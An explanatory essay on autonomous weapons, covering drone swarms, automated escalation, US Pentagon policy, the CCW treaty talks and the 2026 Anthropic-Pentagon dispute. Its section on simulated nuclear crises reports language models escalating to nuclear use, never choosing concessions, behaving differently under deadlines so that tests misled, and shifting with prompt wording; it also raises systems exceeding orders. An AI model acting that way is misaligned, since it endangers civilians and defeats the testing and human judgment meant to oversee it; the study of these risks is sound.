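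Supporters can also point out that the 200 strikes hit 184 lawful targets instead of 88, which might shorten the war. If so, four more wrongful attacks could be justified. But this is an argument about winning the war. It needs evidence that the additional strikes helped, and it no longer supports the claim that machines spare innocent people.

### Learning moral judgment from people

Even a machine that recognised everything correctly would need a way to weigh what it recognised. Arkin's laboratory tried to turn the laws of war into formal rules for a robot. For other fields, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong have explored having machines learn from people's moral judgments instead.

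For *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Rachel Freedman, John Dickerson and their colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, varying the patients' age, drinking and general health. They used the answers to estimate how much weight people gave to each feature. They then built these weights into a program that matches donors with patients, which used them to choose between plans that gave kidneys to the same number of people.

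For weapons, researchers could show officers and military lawyers descriptions of thousands of attacks that vary in the number of civilians and the importance of the target, and ask which ones they would approve. The officers could answer calmly and take their time, which they can't do in battle. Combining many answers would reduce the influence of any one person's prejudices, and outsiders could inspect the weights and object to them.

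But the kidney program starts from medical records, while a drone has to infer the facts from sensor data. A model can learn that nobody should shoot a surrendering soldier and still mistake the shadows of his arms for a rifle. Patients also don't disguise themselves to exploit the program, as an enemy would. And because the program used the learned weights only to break ties, it never had to decide how many patients to sacrifice for some other goal, which is the kind of trade-off proportionality requires.

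It also matters whose judgments the machine learns from. Anyone might need a kidney one day, so the people who answer such a survey have some reason to be fair to everyone the program affects. Officers judging attacks on a foreign town have no such reason, and the town's residents would probably have no say. A model that learned only from soldiers like those in the Iraq survey would learn partly from the 17% who thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Researchers could exclude those answers, but they would then be using their own moral judgment, or the law, to decide which soldiers the model should learn from.

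A learned model would be easier to justify if it could only block attacks that a person had already approved. A mistake in its weights would then usually stop the army from hitting a target, though it might sometimes leave soldiers under fire without help. If the model could also start attacks, the same mistake could kill people whom no officer would have chosen to attack.

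## Security risks of letting machines kill

A drone that could always tell civilians from soldiers could still make massacres easier, because its owner could use it to target civilians. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns for a ban, thinks both sides of the debate have paid too much attention to accidental targeting. Russell (2022) argues that the weapons' effects on warfare and on the balance of power between states and armed groups matter more. The World Economic Forum's *What if* (2015) makes a similar point about the claim that machines would spare civilians. That claim assumes that armies would use machines in the same places and for the same purposes as soldiers, which is like assuming that cruise missiles would only replace spears.

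The security case consists of several claims about cause and effect, and some have much better support than others.

### One person and a million weapons

Shooting thousands of people takes many people who are willing to shoot, and a government can't always find them. Remotely piloted drones don't remove this limit, since each one in the air needs a pilot. The number of people an attack requires is

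operators needed = weapons ÷ weapons per operator.

Flying 10,000 piloted drones at once takes 10,000 pilots. If software finds and attacks the targets, ten people who can each launch 1,000 drones are enough. If a single command launches all the drones, one person can carry out the attack, whether it uses 10,000 drones or a million.

Russell expects the result to be "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill at close range with three grams of explosive, and a shipping container could hold a million of them. A swarm could kill every male in a city between the ages of 12 and 60 and leave the buildings standing. A drone war could grow from ten deaths to 100,000 without crossing an obvious threshold like the one for nuclear weapons. Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, dramatised this in the short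 film *Slaughterbots* (2017), in which an arms company's chief executive shows off palm-sized drones and unknown attackers then use them against members of Congress and students.

Some of this is feasible. In 2018 a Swiss government centre set off a three-gram charge against a model head and concluded that a person would be very unlikely to survive. Russell guessed in an interview with Crowder (2017) that a wartime crash programme could mass-produce such weapons in less than two years. But the World Economic Forum (2022) reported that a fully autonomous quadcopter still had to be about 50 centimetres across to carry its computer and power supply, though special chips could shrink it to a few centimetres. A million weapons would fit in a 40-foot container, which holds about 67 cubic metres, only if each took up no more space than two or three matchboxes. If the drones were 50 centimetres across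 and 20 high, only about 1,300 would fit.

In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, called the film science fiction. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he rejected: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence works against them, that governments can't keep them from terrorists, and that terrorists can mount large coordinated attacks. He pointed out that even chicken wire would stop drones that small.

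Chicken wire can protect a building whose occupants expect an attack, but not a crowd in the street. Ordinary war gives governments enough reason to build small drones in huge numbers, as Ukraine and Russia have found, even if they have no plans for a massacre. It is much harder to predict whether anyone would use the drones for mass killing, so the claim about scale is strongest as a claim about what would become possible.

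### Armed groups and repressive governments

Autonomous weapons don't need the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons do. The Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia carried civilian computers that cost a few hundred dollars, and anyone who obtains targeting software can copy it for free. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) quotes a reply to Scharre in which Russell and three co-authors argued that an arms race would therefore shift power away from states. Treaties and trade restrain most governments, but not armed groups.

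*Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018) cites massed drone attacks that several armed groups had launched in the few weeks before February 2018. These attacks support both sides of the debate. They suggest that such groups would use autonomous drones if they had them, but also that the groups can do a lot of harm without them, and that a ban on autonomy would not stop people from building crude weapons at home.

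The number of weapons probably matters more than whether a group can build one. A workshop might convert dozens of civilian drones, but tens of thousands would require factories, suppliers or a friendly government. So the World Economic Forum wanted states to agree on measures against converting civilian products in very large numbers. An arms embargo may not stop a friendly government from supplying weapons. Russell notes that Kargu-2 drones turned up in Libya despite a complete UN arms embargo.

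A repressive government could use autonomous weapons against its own citizens without having to smuggle anything. It may already have photographs and addresses for most of them, and it could give a weapon a list of faces to target as easily as an army could give it pictures of tanks.

### Wars without casualties at home

Governments usually worry about how many of their own soldiers a war will kill, if only because voters do. If machines do the fighting, fewer of those soldiers die, and governments may consider some wars worthwhile that they would otherwise have rejected, even though people on the other side would still die.

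Using robots to protect soldiers might shift more of the harm of war to civilians. Defenders of autonomous weapons sometimes hope that robots will end up fighting only robots. Russell replies that countries could then settle wars "by playing tiddlywinks", but he thinks real wars end when one side can't bear any more death and destruction. If he is right, a country that has lost its robots will fight on until its people are suffering.

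Little evidence shows that autonomy itself makes wars more likely. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones already let governments attack without risking their own personnel, so removing the remote pilot affects the decision to attack much less than removing the crew did. Governments can also find restraint easier when they lose a machine with no one aboard. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off retaliatory air strikes, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have found restraint harder to justify if a crew had died.

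### Machines that react to each other

Two navies could patrol the same strait with unmanned boats programmed to return fire at once and alert the boats nearby. This is a reasonable order, since a boat that waits may be sunk. But if a sensor mistakes the glint of a wave for a muzzle flash, its boat could fire, and the other side's boats would fire back within half a second. Ten seconds later both fleets would be shooting, and each commander's screen would show an enemy attack.

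On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Scharre discussed the idea of a "battlefield singularity", in which machines make the decisions in large-scale war. The closest thing to a real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, which Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) cite in *Delegating Destruction*. Automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in minutes. Prices recovered after an exchange paused trading in a key contract for five seconds, but nobody has the authority to pause fighting between two hostile navies.

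People can also break such a chain. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the warning was a computer error and didn't pass it on to his superiors.

Supporters of automation answer that it can give governments more time. They say better warning systems would raise fewer false alarms, and a country that knows its missiles will fire back automatically doesn't have to launch at the first sign of an attack. The claim about false alarms is plausible, but warning systems can improve without any power to launch. To rely on automatic retaliation, a government would have to trust the system more just as it removes the person who might notice a mistake.

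### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Armies have begun to use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to summarise intelligence and suggest courses of action. Researchers have therefore tested what these models choose to do in invented crises.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced an intention, then secretly chose an action that didn't have to match it. The 30 actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one player used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that gave something up, even when it was losing. When one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

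In war games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back, its rivals exploited this, and it lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons in every one. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but in two of them GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a harsher one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Payne sometimes writes as if GPT-5.2 had been willing to start an all-out war. It adds that the game ended at that point, so nobody could respond once the attack was known to be unintended. Both objections seem right, but the accidents are still worrying, because once a player is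 threatening a nuclear strike, a small error is enough to start a nuclear war.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that war games played by AI models reveal how the models behave, not how human leaders would. They aren't surprised that the models escalate, because published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons. This is a good reason not to predict human wars from these games, but the escalation still matters to an army that takes advice from a model trained on the same writing.

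*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. The study put 76 crisis scenarios to eight models, varied which country the model was advising, and asked every question five times. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

Repetition explains part of the difference from Payne's 95%. His games averaged about 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used at least once in 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the difference presumably comes from tension building during a game and from rules that reward winning.

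The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions, and for 24% the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree just as much. But an officer who asks a model once sees one confident answer and cannot tell whether a second would be different.

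Small changes in wording can greatly change what a model recommends. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy a defenceless rival. When the country was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike in 40% of runs in English and never in Japanese. Telling it to do all its reasoning in English raised the English rate from 40% to 93%. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, recommended a strike in most runs whatever the language. Touchent had framed the question as a board game, because some models refused to answer it directly, and had told the models that their leaders expected to win. The rates are therefore weak evidence of what the models would do in a real crisis. The effect of the added instruction is more informative, because few people would expect it to change the decision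 at all.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) think this sensitivity makes the problem manageable. They ran a 14-day war game with eight fictional countries, all played by one small model. Adding fewer than 50 words to the prompt, asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate, cut its average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Tension still rose over the two weeks, and nobody knows whether the fix works as well in larger models. An officer who wants a tougher plan could also add a short instruction that makes the model more aggressive.

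### Threats that a machine would carry out

Leaders may have a reason to let a computer control nuclear launches even if they think it dangerous. A threat to attack a nuclear-armed country is hard to make credible, because carrying it out would be suicidal. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other, one can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A computer that launches automatically might make a nuclear threat credible in the same way, by showing that leaders can't back down.

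The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation, known as Dead Hand. When switched on, it monitored for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and checked whether the leadership still answered. If it detected an explosion and got no answer, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a bunker, who still had to give the order.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether nuclear threats work better when the launch is fully automated. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO responds with missiles or aircraft. Some participants read that President Putin would decide whether to launch, and others read that a computer would do so automatically. Among 800 members of the British public, those who read about the computer rated the chance of a nuclear strike 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about Putin.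 In the computer group, 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9% in the Putin group. For a second sample of about 1,060 people, the researchers removed the sentence saying that a computer and not Putin would make the final decision. The automated threat still seemed more credible, but the effect on people's willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

The researchers then asked 117 British Members of Parliament about both versions. Support for defying Russia was about nine points lower when the threat was automated. The MPs put the chance of a nuclear strike at about 39% in both versions, so a higher estimate of that risk can't explain the drop. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, or thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are guesses, and with only 117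 respondents the true difference could be well above or below nine points. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had also confirmed that the system was on, which made the threat unusually convincing.

Even so, a leader might read these results as a reason to build an automated launch system, but a rival could build one too, leaving neither side able to back down. Members of the public also rated an accidental launch about 13 points more likely with the computer, though MPs did not. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reported that automated threats raised public support for military spending more than vague threats did, so the country making the threat might later face a better-armed opponent.

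### Hackers, shared faults and machines that exceed their orders

Russell warns that an enemy who got into the software of an autonomous force could turn the weapons against their owners once a war started. Spies can persuade soldiers to switch sides too, but usually only a few at a time.

Ordinary faults have the same property. If 1,000 soldiers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of wrongly opening fire on any given day, one of them will do so per day on average. If 1,000 drones share a fault that a rare condition triggers on one day in 1,000, the average is the same, but the army could easily go two years without seeing the fault, and then all 1,000 drones would attack at once.

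An advantage of shared software is that one repair fixes every drone. Hackers can't break into a drone during its flight if it has no radio link, but its owners can't call it back either. An army therefore has to decide whether being hacked or being unable to recall the drone is the greater risk.

Today's attack drones match shapes and don't make plans, so they can hardly exceed their orders in any meaningful sense. More general systems might do so if armies let them direct whole groups of weapons. Tests might reveal this behavior beforehand, but an army that fears falling behind in a war may be unwilling to give up a system that mostly works.

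### An army that can't refuse

Rulers who want to shoot protesters or stay in power illegally need soldiers to obey them. In August 1991 plotters in Moscow ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, and the army went in without him. But rulers have to consider that their soldiers might refuse, and a machine army would remove most of that risk.

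Defenders can reply that engineers could program the machines to refuse to attack unarmed crowds, and that this rule would be more reliable than a frightened conscript's conscience. Machines also don't plot coups of their own, as armies often have. But whoever controls the software can remove the rule, and a ruler planning a massacre has good reason to do so first. Technicians could refuse to load the new version, but the ruler would have to persuade or replace only a few dozen people instead of whole divisions. A country could require several independent institutions to approve such changes, which would help as long as those institutions stayed independent.

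### Why armies may want them anyway

Russell is alarmed that a few people could launch thousands of weapons, but that ability is attractive to a small country with a large neighbour. If ten people can launch 10,000 drones, a country short of soldiers can still inflict heavy losses on an invader. Deterrence of this kind might prevent wars without threatening civilians. It works less well against attackers nobody can identify, like those in *Slaughterbots*, because the victim doesn't know whom to punish.

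Massed drones also create a need for automated defence. If 1,000 arrive within a minute and a gunner needs ten seconds to shoot down each one, each gunner can stop six, so the defenders need 167 gunners. Software could handle the whole attack. This is probably the strongest military argument for autonomy, but stopping drones doesn't require letting machines choose to kill people. Russell leaves anti-missile systems out of his proposed ban because their targets are missiles. The distinction is imperfect, since Patriot batteries have shot down airmen, but a defence that fires only at small unmanned objects would seldom kill anyone directly.

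A country that requires a live human decision for each strike is at a disadvantage if its enemy doesn't. If jamming stops 80% of the drones that need a radio link, that country must send 5,000 to get 1,000 through, while an enemy whose drones work without the link needs to send only 1,000. Controlling drones through long fibre-optic cables can reduce this disadvantage, because jammers can't affect the cables. Both armies in Ukraine fly some drones this way, although the cable limits how far a drone can go.

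Russell's best precedent for restraint is biological weapons. President Nixon gave them up in 1969, without waiting for other countries, because cheap weapons of mass killing would have made the United States less safe. The comparison works fairly well for swarms built to kill civilians, but less well for a drone that attacks tanks, because a powerful army has good reason to want one.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme. Cheating on a treaty on autonomous weapons could be even easier. The Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021) lists verification and attribution among the difficulties. A piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same machine with different software, and an army can switch the software soon after inspectors leave. An agreement on the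 number of weapons or their minimum size would be much easier to check than one on whether a human or a machine makes the decision, because a million weapons need factories, explosives and storage. However, it would still allow a small autonomous force.

### If a person approves every attack

Requiring a person to approve each target would help most with the risk of large-scale killing. At 20 seconds per target, approving a million targets would take about 5,600 hours, which is an eight-hour shift for nearly 700 people. At ten minutes per target, the same shift would require more than 20,000 people. Even hasty approval would stop one person from killing a million people with a single command. The requirement would do less to restrain a dictator, who could probably find 700 loyal followers, and nothing if the dictator could switch it off.

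In the strait, a delay of 20 seconds would give both commanders a chance to notice that the first shot was a mistake. But they might lose some boats during the delay, and a crew that believes it is under attack will probably approve firing.

Requiring a person to approve each attack would do little to reduce other dangers. A government can start a war without risking its soldiers by using remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous ones. Armed groups won't follow the rule. A hacker who can't fire the weapons may still be able to alter what the person approving the attack sees.

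Advice from machines is the hardest of these risks to guard against, because a government can depend on it while keeping every promise of human control. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, warn that people may come to carry out a model's proposals "with minimal deliberation", which in effect leaves the model in charge. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* cites an American law and a 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons with people. Jensen and colleagues say that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, have said something similar, though Schwartz and Horowitz think Russia has made no such pledge. None of these commitments covers who writes the list of options. If that list is drafted by a model that never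 proposes a concession, like the ones in Payne's games, the president still makes the final decision but may never see the option of backing down.

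## What states and AI companies now allow

Governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches but have made no such shared promise about ordinary weapons. As of December 2026, no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. On the usual reading of the law, an army that sends a drone to search a field for soldiers does not break the law merely by letting software choose which ones to attack. Existing limits come from the general law of war and from national policies, which governments can rewrite. In 2026 an AI company also tried to set a limit through its contract, but the Pentagon refused.

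### The law that already applies

The rules of distinction and proportionality bind the people who plan and launch an attack, whatever weapon they use. Before adopting a new weapon, states that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether its use would break the law. Where no treaty rule applies, the Martens Clause refers to the "dictates of public conscience", though lawyers disagree about how much this adds.

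The one exception, under the broad definition of an autonomous weapon, is the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which are a very simple kind of autonomous weapon. The ban applies only to the states that have joined the treaty, which do not include the United States, Russia or China.

None of these rules settles how much a commander must know about the people a weapon will attack. One army could limit its drones to one square kilometre for ten minutes, another to 100 square kilometres for a day, and both could claim to be obeying the law.

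### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The United States has published unusually detailed rules on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon first issued them in 2012, and the current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

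That does not mean a person must approve each attack. The directive explains how the Pentagon may develop and field weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. A 2018 US government paper said there is "not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon that will then find its own targets. Defense One therefore overstates the directive when it says Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets. When the 2023 version came out, Breaking Defense quoted a comment that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

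The directive adds a review. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it. They must verify, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that its design accounts for risks to people and things that aren't targets, and that it will complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If the weapon can't do that, it must break off the attack or request more input from the operator. A drone with no radio link can't request input, so it would have to break off. A substantial change to the software, the targets or the setting requires a new review.

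The directive sets no maximum time or area. It also exempts many weapons from the senior review, as the examples in earlier sections show.

| Weapon | How the directive classes it | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that steers itself to a truck its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Anti-ship missile that locks on after launch | Semi-autonomous, if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen ship is in view | No |
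| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles while a crew member can stop it | Autonomous | No |
| Loitering munition that hunts for radars | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drone that searches a field for soldiers | Autonomous | Yes |
| Anti-personnel mine | Outside the directive | No |

The exemptions for supervised defensive weapons cover only attacks on equipment, so an autonomous weapon that selects people needs the review unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives it for "urgent military need". Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver.

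The directive also leaves out systems that are not weapons. Maven, which helps staff identify targets, therefore appears to fall outside it, however little time an officer spends on each target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating all the steps from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would bring software like Maven under the rules, and it would probably change current American practice more than a stricter rule for drones would.

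### The rewrite that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, required the defense secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. One stated aim was to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) quoted that phrase in a letter to the Pentagon, asking how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops and warning that an accident could lead the United States to lose access to bases or airspace abroad. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the definitions, because people were using terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

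The update was due on 3 September. The public text is still the one dated 25 January 2023, so the update is apparently either late or unpublished. American law requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days, so some lawmakers could see a new version before the public does.

The Pentagon has meanwhile continued to pursue these weapons. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Despite its name, the command's approved mission is to build cheap "unmanned capabilities" in large numbers, which could include piloted drones. But whoever runs it will have a strong reason to want fewer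 pilots per drone.

In October a congressional watchdog reported that the Pentagon's AI projects, some of them weapons, don't always closely follow its AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, so such lapses could weaken the review too.

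### What other governments want

Russia holds that existing law governs autonomous weapons. In a working paper cited by JURIST, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary guidelines to a treaty, and has long argued in the CCW that autonomy could make attacks more precise and so protect civilians.

Both sides agree that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons. But that law gives little guidance for when a commander couldn't have foreseen what the software would attack, which is the case that worries those who think existing law is not enough.

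China has called for a ban, but its definition is so narrow that the ban would prohibit very little. Its 2022 working paper listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon: it is lethal, no person intervenes at any stage, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns in ways that go beyond what people expect. Few armies would want a weapon with all five. The drones at Bakhmut may have had some of these features, but they are not known to have learned anything in flight.

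Ukraine's ban on drones that select human targets by themselves is only national policy, so the government could loosen it. Ukraine is short of soldiers and Russia jams its radio links, so it has an obvious interest in keeping the option of using such drones.

The number of states that want a treaty has grown. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). The number passed 70 during a session in March 2026, after a group of African states joined, the peace organisation WILPF reported. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the CCW among them, just over half of the convention's 128. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand have led the campaign for binding rules.

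### Ban some, regulate the rest

Most supporters of a treaty favour a two-part proposal that the Red Cross has backed since 2021. The first part would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't adequately predict or explain. The second part would regulate the rest. Armies could use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where there are no civilians. They would also have to limit the area, duration and number of attacks, and make sure a person could step in.

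Under this proposal the drones at Bakhmut would be illegal, because they searched for soldiers. The Zaporizhzhia drone would also be illegal, because a propane tank isn't military by nature and a petrol station is full of civilians. A navy could keep its automatic missile defences. A Harpy hunting radars might be legal if its crew limited its search to a small, empty area and had a way to call it off.

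A drone that targets trucks will kill their drivers, but an army could call it an anti-vehicle weapon and so avoid the ban on targeting people. Drafters could extend the ban to any object likely to have people in it, but the ban would then cover most tanks, and many governments that now support a treaty would probably object.

The Red Cross proposal would restrict armies far more than Directive 3000.09 does. The directive requires that a weapon do what its commander intends, but the proposal would ban some uses even if the commander intends them.

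### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The CCW takes decisions by consensus, which in practice gives every member a veto. Its expert group, the GGE on LAWS, worked under the same rule, and the group's *Rolling text* (2025) stated that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". On 4 September 2026, the last day of the group's talks, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for Reuters that US and Russian opposition had put any agreement in doubt. The group did adopt a report that day, but the agreement was weak. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said it would join only on its own "clear understanding" of the text.

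The experts' mandate ended in 2026, so the CCW's Review Conference in November had to decide what came next. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed negotiating a treaty, with 15 days of talks in 2027 and 15 in 2028. The seven leading states had wanted 25 days and a draft within one year.

On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution that urged the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". It passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it. A General Assembly resolution can't bind the CCW, and "instrument" can mean a treaty or a set of guidelines.

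The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia delayed the start by disputing observers' rights, as Arete News reported in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots announced a new count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument.

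*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the proposal's wording changed. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which usually mark disagreement, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday, a new draft offered a "framework protocol", though nobody seemed sure what that was. Overnight, it became a plain protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".

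Under the text as it stood at about two on Saturday morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing him to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions had been removed.

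The conference adopted that version, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s account. The experts have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

People described this outcome very differently. Løvold, who clearly wants a treaty, says the instrument has "no clear content". The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the decision a "significant step forward". The Russian state news agency Sputnik went further in *各国同意两年内制定监管致命自主武器协议* (2026), whose title says that states have agreed to draw up an agreement regulating these weapons within two years. The article cites Thöni as saying that the work will specify which weapons the law of war prohibits and which ones states may regulate. That sounds like the two-part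 proposal, although the mandate no longer mentions prohibitions.

In 2021 states told the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as the United Nations (2022) recorded. In 2023 the task became to "consider and formulate" a "set of elements of an instrument", according to the United Nations (2025). Now it is to elaborate an instrument. The verb is the same as in 2021, but the experts must produce something more definite. That is some progress, but Russia or the United States can still block the result in 2028, and both have already said they don't want binding rules.

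Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, without the countries that object. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and for cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty wouldn't bind Russia or the United States, but it could ban these weapons for many other armies and make it harder for companies in those countries to supply them.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, was working for the Pentagon, including on classified networks. Its terms prohibited using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts should allow "any lawful use", which was incompatible with both restrictions.

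In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic until the afternoon of Friday the 27th to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the Pentagon had no interest in illegal surveillance or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would end the partnership and declare the company a supply-chain risk. Officials also raised the possibility of compelling Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

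Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. He did not argue that killing requires a human mind, so better technology could remove his objection. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that its product was essential to national security.

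In 2026, the two sides disagreed mainly about who could set limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. If we take both at their word, they hardly disagreed about what the Pentagon should do with it. The Pentagon was reasonably concerned that a supplier might withdraw a tool mid-operation because it disapproved of how soldiers were using it. But a promise to use Claude only lawfully would have been a weak limit. Neither the law of war nor Directive 3000.09 prohibits fully autonomous weapons, so the promise would have allowed a use that the Pentagon said it didn't want.

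On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced that he was declaring the company a supply-chain risk. It is ordinary for a dissatisfied customer to end a contract, but the label was far more unusual because it is meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Newspapers reported that US forces were still using Claude, through Maven, when the attacks on Iran began the next day. Anthropic's exceptions did not prohibit this use, because people formally approved the targets.

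Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the president's order and the blacklisting, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law while it heard the case. Neither ruling decided whether the Pentagon may use AI in autonomous weapons.

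### What other companies accepted

Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes on classified systems. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced an agreement within hours of Anthropic's deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement included the principle that humans are responsible for the use of force, including by autonomous weapons.

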